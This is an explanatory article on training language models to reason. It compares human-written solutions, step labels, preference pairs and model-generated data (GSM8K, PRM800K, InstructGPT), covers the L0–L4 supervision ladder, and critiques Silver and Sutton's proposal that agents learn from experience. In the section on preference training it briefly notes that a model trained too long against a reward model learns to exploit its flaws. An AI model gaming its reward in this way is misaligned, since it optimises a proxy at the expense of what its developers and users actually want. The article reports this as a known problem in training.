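# The limits of human-annotated reasoning data, and training language models on their own experience

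## How language models learn to reason, and what people supply

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first taught such models to reason, or work through a problem in written steps, by giving them human-written solutions and human judgments. This material is expensive, often requires experts, and may limit a model to what its annotators can produce or recognise. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that models should learn mainly from their own attempts, scored by their outcomes. How much this would reduce people's role depends on what they contributed, and a school arithmetic problem can illustrate most of those contributions.

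*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many cookies each person gets. To help a model learn from this problem, people can write out a solution: four times two makes eight dozen, eight times twelve makes 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 makes six. They can also let the model try first and then judge its attempt, as a whole or step by step. Or they can supply only the number 6 and have a program compare it with the model's answer.

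Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tried all three on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Supplying the answer takes one to four tokens of human labelling per problem, while a written solution takes hundreds. The model that learned from answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for the model that learned from written solutions. But among problems with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the second's. In one such problem, a man called Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly gave 12 masks for two days, after writing that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day".

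The size of the gap in reasoning errors is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong. The answer-only model still received some human reasoning, since its prompt contained five worked solutions.

The remaining option was to judge the model's own attempts. Annotators marked the first serious mistake in each solution. Every step before it counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. Uesato and colleagues used these step labels to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and used it to choose among 96 attempts per problem. This reduced reasoning errors to 3.5%. A reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right reduced them to 4.4%. Its scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is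 easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to correct answers.

### Pretraining and the chain of thought

All of these methods start from a model that has learned language through pretraining. Developers take a network with random parameters and adjust them, over trillions of tokens of text, so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the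 weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops.

A large base model can still reason to some extent if the prompt shows it how. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight worked examples by hand and placed them before each new question. The model then wrote its own chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the final answer. Prompted this way, with no change to its parameters, Google's PaLM 540B did better on GSM8K than a version of GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had trained on thousands of such problems.

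Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning steps themselves caused the gain. When the model printed a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. So neither the extra computation nor a reminder of relevant facts explains the gain. The technique helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. Training can bring the benefit to smaller models, though. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write the full solution, compared with 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly.

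### Learning from examples and from preferences

Cobbe and colleagues trained that model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Each example pairs a problem $x$ with a written solution $y$, and training drives down a loss, which for one example is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n$ for the number of tokens in the solution. The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gives to the solution's next token, given the problem and all the earlier tokens. Training averages the loss over all the examples. The loss is low when the model gives every token of the human solution a high probability, so training rewards the model for imitating human solutions.

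Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that fine-tuning, like pretraining, gives every token the same weight in the loss. In Beth's solution, the final answer, 6, counts no more than the word "cookies". If the annotator makes a mistake, the loss rewards the model for reproducing it. A model that multiplies 24 by four, which is also a valid step, gets no credit when the example says eight dozen.

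Preference training asks people to choose between responses instead of writing them. Annotators see several responses to the same prompt and rank them, and a reward model $r$ learns to assign scores such that

$$P(\text{a person prefers } y_w \text{ to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The wider the gap in scores, the more confident the prediction. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. Lambert describes the effect of preference training as largely one of style, along with smaller gains in ability. The reward model is only a stand-in for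 the annotators, and a language model that trains against it for too long learns to exploit the places where the two differ.

### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training text. It writes an attempt $y$ at problem $x$, the attempt receives a reward, and training changes the parameters so that the expected reward $J$ goes up. The basic formula for that change is the policy gradient:

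$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the problems and the model's own attempts at them. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make attempt $y$ more likely. The factor $A(x,y)$, the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. It determines how far to move the parameters, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

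Suppose the model makes eight attempts at Beth's problem and two of them arrive at 6. The correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. (GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 model, computes its baseline from a group of attempts like this.) Training makes the whole text of a successful attempt more likely, including any harmless false steps, which is how a solution like Tyrion's survives. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

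Wang and colleagues write both formulas in a common form, which shows that each raises the log-probability of some text. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply the text and its weight is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the model supplies the text and the weight depends on the reward. The calculation uses only the reward's value, so anything that returns a number can provide it. This can be a reward model, as in RLHF, or a verifier, which is a procedure that checks a result, for instance by matching an answer, running a test suite or checking a formal proof. Training a model on its own attempts with rewards from a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

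Developers usually combine these methods. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting what data a model has trained on, describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, with reinforcement learning as the other main method. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million that went into pretraining its base model, and that share has since grown at the leading laboratories.

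### Six human inputs

A claim that a model learned "without human data" can mean many things, because people contribute to this process at six points:

1. Pretraining text, which already contains a great deal of worked mathematics, argument and code.
2. Problems. The writers of GSM8K composed Beth's problem, and its designers decided that nothing in the set would go beyond early algebra.
3. Answers, such as the 6.
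4. Reasoning examples, whether thousands of written solutions for fine-tuning or eight in a prompt.
5. Judgments of quality, which include preferences between responses, step labels and written marking criteria.
6. The verifier or environment: the program that compares answers, the test suite, the proof checker, the rules of a game, or the software in which a model acts.

Everything on this list is a human prior, meaning something that people built into the process before or during learning. A method can drop one input and rely more on another. Answers and verifiers are easily confused, but supplying them takes people very different amounts of work. One program that compares two numbers can check answers to every problem in GSM8K, but each problem needs its own correct answer, such as the 6 for Beth's. Problems matter even when scoring is flawless. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling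 Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that the choice of tasks determines which of a model's failures training can expose, and no reward can reveal a weakness in a subject that the problems never cover.

### The ladder from L0 to L4

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues sorted training methods into five levels by how much of the work people must keep doing while the model learns. The right-hand column applies each level to arithmetic.

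| Level | What keeps the learning going | With problems like Beth's |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person's answer, preference or judgment for each training instance | Someone supplies the 6 |
| L1 | Human criteria in a reusable reward model, marking scheme or model judge | A reward model that learned from human judgments scores solutions to new problems |
| L2 | Rewards from the model's confidence, agreement among its attempts, available references or outcomes in an environment; tasks still come mostly from outside | The model solves each problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct |
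| L3 | Tasks and environments that emerge or change during learning, within goals and limits that people set | The model also writes new problems, harder ones as it improves |
| L4 | Model, rewards, tasks and environments that develop together in a lasting loop | Solver, problem writer and scorer all change in response to one another, and people set the aims and audit the results |

Yang and colleagues place reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with an answer key at L0, which is surprising because no person reads the attempts. Their reason is that every new problem needs a new answer, so the human work grows with the training set. The ladder sorts sources of supervision, and one training run may draw on several. RLHF, for example, uses preferences, which are L0, and a reward model that learns from them, which is L1.

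The boundaries between the levels are unclear in places. "Available references" count as L2, while an answer that someone wrote for the task counts as L0, although the two may be identical text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a separate answer for every task stays close to L0 whatever the scoring method. Whether the human work can be reused is a more reliable distinction, since the rules of a game or a programming language can judge any number of new attempts without further human work.

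The highest level is an ideal. Yang and colleagues find no system that runs the whole loop without outside input, because every system they examine still depends on fixed software, game rules, sources of tasks or evaluation goals that come from outside.

They also limit the ladder's scope to who does the work during learning. It does not measure how capable, reliable or well aligned a model is, or how much human knowledge went into the model and its tools beforehand. One of their diagrams labels the upper levels "human-free reward" and "human-free experience", with a note that neither means an absence of human influence. Pretraining text, by far the largest of the six inputs, has no place on the ladder. A model that invents its own problems at L3 and one that works through an answer key at L0 may have started from the same base model, pretrained on trillions of tokens.

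## Human-written solutions, step labels and preference pairs

Between 2021 and 2023, OpenAI paid people for written solutions, then for preferences between responses, then for step labels. Language models have since taken over much of that work, largely because hiring people is expensive. Human data also has limits that more money does less to fix: experts are scarce, raters disagree, and a finished solution doesn't show how its writer found it.

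### Three datasets, 2021 to 2023

GSM8K's problems and solutions came from freelancers on Upwork and from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Cobbe and colleagues asked for problems that took two to eight steps to solve, with solutions that explained as much of the working as possible in the writer's own style. They checked quality by comparing different workers' answers, and the workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the final problems.

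Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems. They estimated that scoring 80% would take either a model with 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3, or at least a hundred times more training data. They made better progress by reusing the human answers to label a model's own attempts. A fine-tuned model attempted each problem 100 times, and a program marked all 750,000 attempts by their final answers. They then trained a reward model (the "verifier" of their title) on these marks to pick out good attempts. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

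More data eventually took small models past 80% on GSM8K, but that data was written by a language model, not by people. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5-turbo to write new problems similar to existing ones and solve them in Python. Models of only 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data reached 81.5%.

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check a response against. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to teach GPT-3 to do what users ask. A screening test measured how well the contractors recognised harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts and ranked model responses to 33,000. Ranking is efficient because putting nine responses in order gives 36 pairwise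 comparisons.

Raters preferred the responses of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Little of the work involved the kind of reasoning in GSM8K, because the largest group of prompts asked for pieces of writing. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model follows the preferences of one particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

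In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, and had workers label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To qualify, workers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The project collected 1,085,590 labels. After discarding quality checks and unfinished work, the team had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, a dataset it named PRM800K.

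At first the workers could write a step themselves if all the suggested steps were wrong. They ended up extending solutions that made no progress, so the team switched to showing them complete solutions and had them stop at the first mistake. The team also began to favor solutions with a wrong final answer that the current reward model scored highly. These were the most useful because each had to contain an error that the reward model had missed. In a later simulation, a similar selection rule made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

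The finished reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, with up to 1,860 attempts to choose from on each. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, it scored 72.9% with 100 attempts, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. However, the two reward models had trained on different solutions, and human labels cost too much for a controlled comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large reward model instead of human workers to label data for smaller ones. When the solutions were the same, step labels beat answer labels at every dataset size. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of label in final-answer accuracy on GSM8K, which Lightman and colleagues think was because the earlier study had far fewer step labels. Lightman and colleagues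 used their reward models only to choose among attempts, not to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Models as labellers

Lightman and colleagues used a model to label steps to save money, and this has since become a method in its own right. *VersaPRM* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the correct answer and used it to find the first wrong step in solutions from many subjects. A manual check of the labels for 30 questions found them about as accurate as PRM800K's. *ScalePRM* (2025) aimed to remove the need for the correct answer also.

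People now mostly audit samples of such labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), they corrected 46 of 450. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for documents while answering questions, the researchers agreed with 84% of a labelling model's judgments on 50 attempts. A stronger language model did a second audit, in which agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the question was whether a thought added anything new and useful. Reasoning steps made up just a tenth of that audit, but they are the steps for which labels would be most valuable when no answer key exists.

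Models have also begun to replace humans in labeling preference pairs. To train R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare each pair of responses four times in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Human annotators still wrote training examples for tasks that had no reliable reward.

### What a dollar buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, followed by direct preference optimization. The two tasks were being helpful in conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They spent \$100, \$200, \$300, \$400 and \$1,000 on each source, and up to \$13,000 on human pairs.

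Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human preference pair costs \$1.30. They took the low end of a range based on a 2022 Anthropic project, which had paid crowdworkers at least \$60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 samples. For each synthetic pair, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote a conversation and two candidate responses, and the larger Qwen-3-32B voted 32 times on which response was better. These synthetic pairs cost 1.02 cents each for helpfulness and 1.94 cents each for summaries. Judging accounted for \$1,053 of the \$1,068 spent on the whole helpfulness set.

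So \$1,000 buys about 769 human pairs (1,000 ÷ 1.30) or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs (1,000 ÷ 0.0102). The table gives the results. The human helpfulness pairs come from HelpSteer3, the best of the three human sources for that task.

| Task | Synthetic pairs, up to \$1,000 | Human pairs, up to \$1,000 | Human pairs, \$13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Most of the gain comes in the first few hundred dollars; then flat for Llama and Qwen, falling for Olmo | Close to the untrained model | Above the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, below it for Olmo |
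| Summaries | Most of the gain comes in the first \$100; then flat or slightly falling | Almost no gain for Olmo and Llama; Qwen gets worse | Below the best synthetic result for all three |

Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the synthetic curves flatten because every pair comes from one small generator and one judge, so additional pairs contain less and less new information. Too many pairs can also make a model worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, the share of comparisons in which its response beat a reference response, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the \$1,000 level, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

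Win rates rose more slowly with human pairs, and Qwen's fell first. Before training, Qwen won 41% of the summary comparisons. After training on 230 human pairs it won 20%, and it needed about 6,000 pairs, or \$7,800, to return to 41%. Perhaps a small training set damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Combining human and synthetic pairs didn't help either. With a budget of \$13,000, 95% to 99% of it spent on human pairs, Llama won between 52% and 56% of summary comparisons, compared with 59% for human pairs alone and 72% for the best synthetic run.

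All these win rates come from comparisons judged by a model, gpt-oss-20b. Two of the researchers checked its judgments on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. By this measure, the model is about as good a judge as another person, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a bias it shares with the model that labelled the synthetic pairs.

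The summary results are more doubtful than the helpfulness results, because length may explain some of the gap between models trained on synthetic pairs and those trained on human pairs. The judge's instructions required a winning summary to be concise, and the models trained on synthetic pairs averaged 92 tokens per summary, compared with 213 for the others.

Even with that discount, human pairs are unlikely to be the better choice on a small budget, since each costs about 127 times as much as a synthetic pair for helpfulness and about 67 times as much for summaries. It is less clear how far this applies to reasoning, since neither task has answers that a program could check. The one-cent price also covers only running two existing models, which were made using other people's text and judgments.

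### Fewer people can judge harder problems

A bright middle-school student can solve every problem in GSM8K, so it was not hard to find people to write the dataset. PRM800K's workers had to be screened with a test and checked continually. They were also given each problem's correct final answer, partly because it helped them clear up their own misunderstandings. That help isn't available for a problem whose answer is unknown. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

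As models improve, the people who write solutions to train them need more skill. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. That is well above the average human entrant, so anyone writing solutions to teach such a model has to be better than most entrants. The score doesn't measure how many such experts there are, but the rising requirement is one reason David Silver and Richard Sutton, among others, think human judgment caps what a model can achieve.

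Better tools can make limited human annotation more useful. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same annotators check preference pairs in three ways and trained a reward model on each result. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the type of task and on what a good response should contain, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines, code execution and strong language models. The annotators' unaided judgment added very little, and the tools that made it useful included the kind of model that might otherwise replace them. Experts can also make better use of their time by writing marking criteria, which a model can then apply to many answers.

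### Disagreement and error

On GSM8K, workers nearly always arrived at the same number, but annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, agreed 72% of the time. Choosing between the two options at random would give 50% agreement.

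In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let Anthropic's crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. This figure compares two groups that may have wanted different things, although Banerjee and colleagues cite it as agreement among annotators.

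A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better and that each rater independently spots it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Agreement of 72.6% then implies that $p$ is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong. The assumption is too simple, because people can also disagree without either being mistaken. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives some evidence of this, since some of the apparent noise in its labels came from asking one question about both helpfulness and safety. Its crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time on a single overall judgment, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they rated the two separately.

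Discussion also helps annotators agree. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Dropping the workers with the poorest agreement, however, brought no improvement.

Liu and colleagues also found many outright errors in public preference data, which comes from both people and models. When they took pairs that had failed their checks and swapped the preferred and rejected responses, training on the reversed pairs improved their reward models. Banerjee and colleagues tested SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. Training on it made all three of their base models worse, even after filtering. A Reddit comment can score highly because it is a joke or because many people happened to see it.

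Models may already be more consistent raters than people for some purposes. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five ratings per response. OpenAI's o3 matched the average human rating better than individual crowdworkers matched the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). When o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked time or subject knowledge. The study measured how well assistants support human agency, so it does not show whether models or people are better at judging proofs.

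### What a finished solution leaves out

Someone solving the GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies might forget that the batches are in dozens, divide 8 by 16, and get half a cookie each. That looks wrong, so they would reread the problem and convert the dozens. The solution in GSM8K goes straight from 8 dozen to 96 cookies to 6 each. Its writer explained the working as asked, but had no reason to include a mistake and its correction in a finished explanation. A model trained to imitate such solutions therefore gets little practice in noticing its own mistakes.

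In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to the models themselves, which they said had no mechanism to correct their own errors once a solution had gone wrong. Later models also write one token at a time but do go back and correct themselves, so the training must have been at least part of the problem. DeepSeek makes a similar point about supervised fine-tuning in general, saying that human responses often leave out explicit reflection and verification.

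PRM800K has a similar gap. Its workers stopped labeling at the first mistake, so its labels contain almost nothing about what a good recovery looks like. DeepSeek points to a related difficulty with long chains of thought. A model may later revise or contradict its early steps, so it is hard to tell from part of an attempt how the whole will turn out.

DeepSeek left human solutions out of R1-Zero's training because it hypothesized that they might limit what the model would explore. R1-Zero learned to reason without them, but that doesn't show that they would have done harm. For R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, mainly to make it more pleasant to read. A language model then rewrote further examples using their edits as a guide, and people checked the results.

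In 2025, Ye, Huang and colleagues in *LIMO*, and Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues in *s1*, each fine-tuned a model on roughly a thousand selected problems with long worked solutions, and got strong results in competition mathematics. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for s1, and LIMO drew on DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. People set the selection standards, but the checking and backtracking in the solutions came from models that had already learned to do both, so these results don't make a case for careful human writing.

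### More data or better data

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether quantity alone helps by adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their training data. The resulting reward model did no better than the one they started with. In a smaller experiment on one round of their process, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points and filtering by people added 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs with human labels added another 0.9.

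The process made its largest gains in the second stage, when models filtered millions of preference pairs and people labelled no new ones. Those models still had human-checked pairs in their prompts, and a reward model trained only on such pairs helped decide what to keep. A modest amount of human judgment therefore set the standard for all the data, and it did not need to grow as the data did.

Price therefore limits quantity, though models have mostly removed that limit for ordinary preference pairs. The shortage of experts also limits quantity, and it lowers quality when a project uses people who cannot follow the problem. Disagreement between labellers lowers quality too, but paying for more labels can partly fix it. In the summarization project, taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the labour. Collecting more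 polished solutions would not supply the missing mistakes and corrections. Those have to come from people recording their rough working or from a model producing its own.

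## Silver and Sutton's proposal to learn from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that AI systems should generate most of their own training data. Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind and created AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had argued that methods that scale with computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The 2025 paper, a book chapter, reports no new experiments, so its argument rests on its premises and the results of earlier systems.

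### The argument

By "experience" Silver and Sutton mean data that an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, generates by interacting with its environment. Their argument has four premises:

1. Useful human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the sources that could still improve a strong model. Theorems and discoveries that nobody has made yet are in none of them.
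2. Human prejudgment limits what training can reward. If experts score an action before seeing what it leads to, the agent can't discover a better strategy that the experts undervalue.
3. A strong agent outgrows any fixed method of making synthetic data. The data has to improve as the agent does.
4. Environments supply plenty of signals to learn from, such as costs, error rates, exam results and energy use.

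Silver and Sutton conclude that agents will have to learn mainly from experience to go far beyond human ability, and that data from experience will eventually exceed human data in scale and quality. Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which started from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated 100 million more.

The paper also explains why the field had turned away from this kind of learning. Reinforcement learning systems had mastered Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II, and AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play. But each game was a closed problem with one exact reward, and the methods did not carry over to open-ended tasks whose goals are hard to define. Language models trained on human text could attempt a wide range of tasks, so researchers largely switched to them. In Silver and Sutton's view, AI lost the ability to discover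 knowledge for itself in the switch, and they want to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

### Four features of the proposed agents

Silver and Sutton want agents to act and learn over long streams of experience. In 2025 a typical language model answered a request and carried little or nothing over to the next one. A health agent of the kind they propose would follow one user's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice based on what had worked. To reach a distant goal, it could also take steps that brought no immediate benefit or even caused a temporary loss.

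An agent in a stream can't wait for the end before it learns, because there may not be one. The paper proposes reviving an older tool for this, the value function $V$, which estimates how much reward lies ahead of a given situation. Sutton's temporal-difference learning (1988) corrects the estimate after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the situation before the step, $s'$ is the situation after it, and $r$ is the reward received during the step. The number $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If a user starts to sleep better and the agent now predicts more reward than it did yesterday, it raises its estimate for yesterday's situation long before the user reaches any fitness goal.

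The agents would also act on the world instead of only exchanging text with a user. They could run code, operate a computer through the same interface a person uses, point a telescope, or move a robot arm in a laboratory. Models had already begun to do this by running their own programs and learning from the output.

Their rewards would be grounded, meaning that they measure what an action causes. Suppose an assistant suggests a cake recipe. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was tasty, that report is a grounded reward. An expert's score based only on reading the recipe is not grounded, because the expert is prejudging the result. People can therefore give grounded rewards, provided that they judge an action after its consequences have occurred.

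Finally, the agents would not have to reason in human terms. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation, and suggest that agents could learn to think in symbols or continuous numbers. They also worry that agents trained on human reasoning would inherit its errors. An agent trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world.

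This history is better evidence for the value of experiments than for non-human reasoning, since the physicists who went beyond Newton used human language and mathematics. Silver and Sutton suggest grounding an agent's reasoning in the world with a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the health agent would predict how the user's heart rate and sleep might respond to each, and it would correct the model when the predictions were wrong.

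### Rewards on two levels

An agent that maximises a single signal, such as steps taken, can't serve every goal a user might have. Silver and Sutton accept this and sketch a two-level scheme. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward made from signals in the environment. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts which signals the reward uses and how it combines them. A neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment.

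Their example is a user who asks the agent to "improve my fitness". The reward might then depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The paper gives no equations, but a simple version would be

$$r_w = w_1\,(\text{gain in steps}) + w_2\,(\text{gain in sleep}) + w_3\,(\text{fall in resting heart rate}),$$

where the weights $w$ say how much each signal counts. The two levels are then

$$\max_w\; U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_w(t)\Big].$$

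The right-hand part is the agent's task of finding the behaviour $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward under the current weights. The left-hand part is the search for the weights whose resulting behaviour gives the user the most satisfaction, $U$.

Suppose all three weights start at 1 and the agent compares two plans. Late-night runs would raise steps by 2 units, cut sleep by 1 and lower heart rate by 0.5, for a reward of 1.5. Lunchtime walks would raise steps and sleep by 0.5 each and lower heart rate by 0.3, for a reward of 1.3. The agent recommends the runs, and after a week the user reports being exhausted. If the upper level then doubles the weight on sleep, the reward for the runs falls to 0.5 and the reward for the walks rises to 1.8, so the agent switches. One complaint has changed how the agent scores every later plan. Silver and Sutton hope that, in this way, "a small amount of human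 data may facilitate a large amount ...".

Much of the human contribution remains, however. The table shows what the scheme does with each of the six inputs from the first section.

| Human input | In the two-level scheme |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Allowed; the paper builds on existing technology and does not ask developers to start from nothing |
| Problems | The user sets the goal |
| Answers | None for fitness; for a user learning Spanish, the reward is an exam result, and people write and mark exams |
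| Reasoning examples | Not required |
| Judgments of quality | The user's reports of satisfaction or discomfort |
| Verifier or environment | Fitness trackers, exams, laboratory instruments and simulators, all made by people |

The scheme mainly removes worked reasoning and expert opinions given in advance. It would combine L1 and L2 on Yang and colleagues' ladder, because feedback shapes a reusable reward function (L1) and outcomes in an environment supply the rewards (L2). Silver and Sutton say that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience.

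### Do the premises hold?

Silver and Sutton give no figures for either part of their claim that human data is running out. They say that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing" but cite no measurement. Developers can also get more from a finite stock of text by selecting from it better. For example, Liu and colleagues' unchecked preference pairs helped only after careful filtering. That result concerns preferences, not the mathematics and science that Silver and Sutton have in mind, so it shows only that the amount of data is a poor measure of its remaining usefulness.

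Silver and Sutton also argue that existing data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. That is true by definition, but a model trained on existing data could still make such discoveries, because a new proof may be an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar steps. The model would still need a way to try arrangements and find out which ones work. Their argument is stronger here, because a fixed collection of human text can't provide feedback on a model's new attempts.

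Silver and Sutton overstate their claim about prejudgment. They say human ratings usually lead to an "impenetrable ceiling", but recognising a good answer can be much easier than producing one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A model can therefore surpass its raters at producing answers as long as they can tell which of its answers are good.

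It can even become a better judge than any single rater, if the raters' mistakes are independent. In the simple model of disagreement in the previous section, each rater picked the better response with probability 0.84. A majority of three such raters is right with probability

$$0.84^3 + 3(0.84^2)(0.16) \approx 0.93,$$

and a reward model trained on thousands of ratings can average out errors in much the same way. But averaging makes things worse when raters share a blind spot. If each has only a 0.3 chance of recognising a certain kind of good answer, a majority of three recognises it with a probability of about 0.22. More raters then bury the good answer more deeply, and training teaches the model to avoid it.

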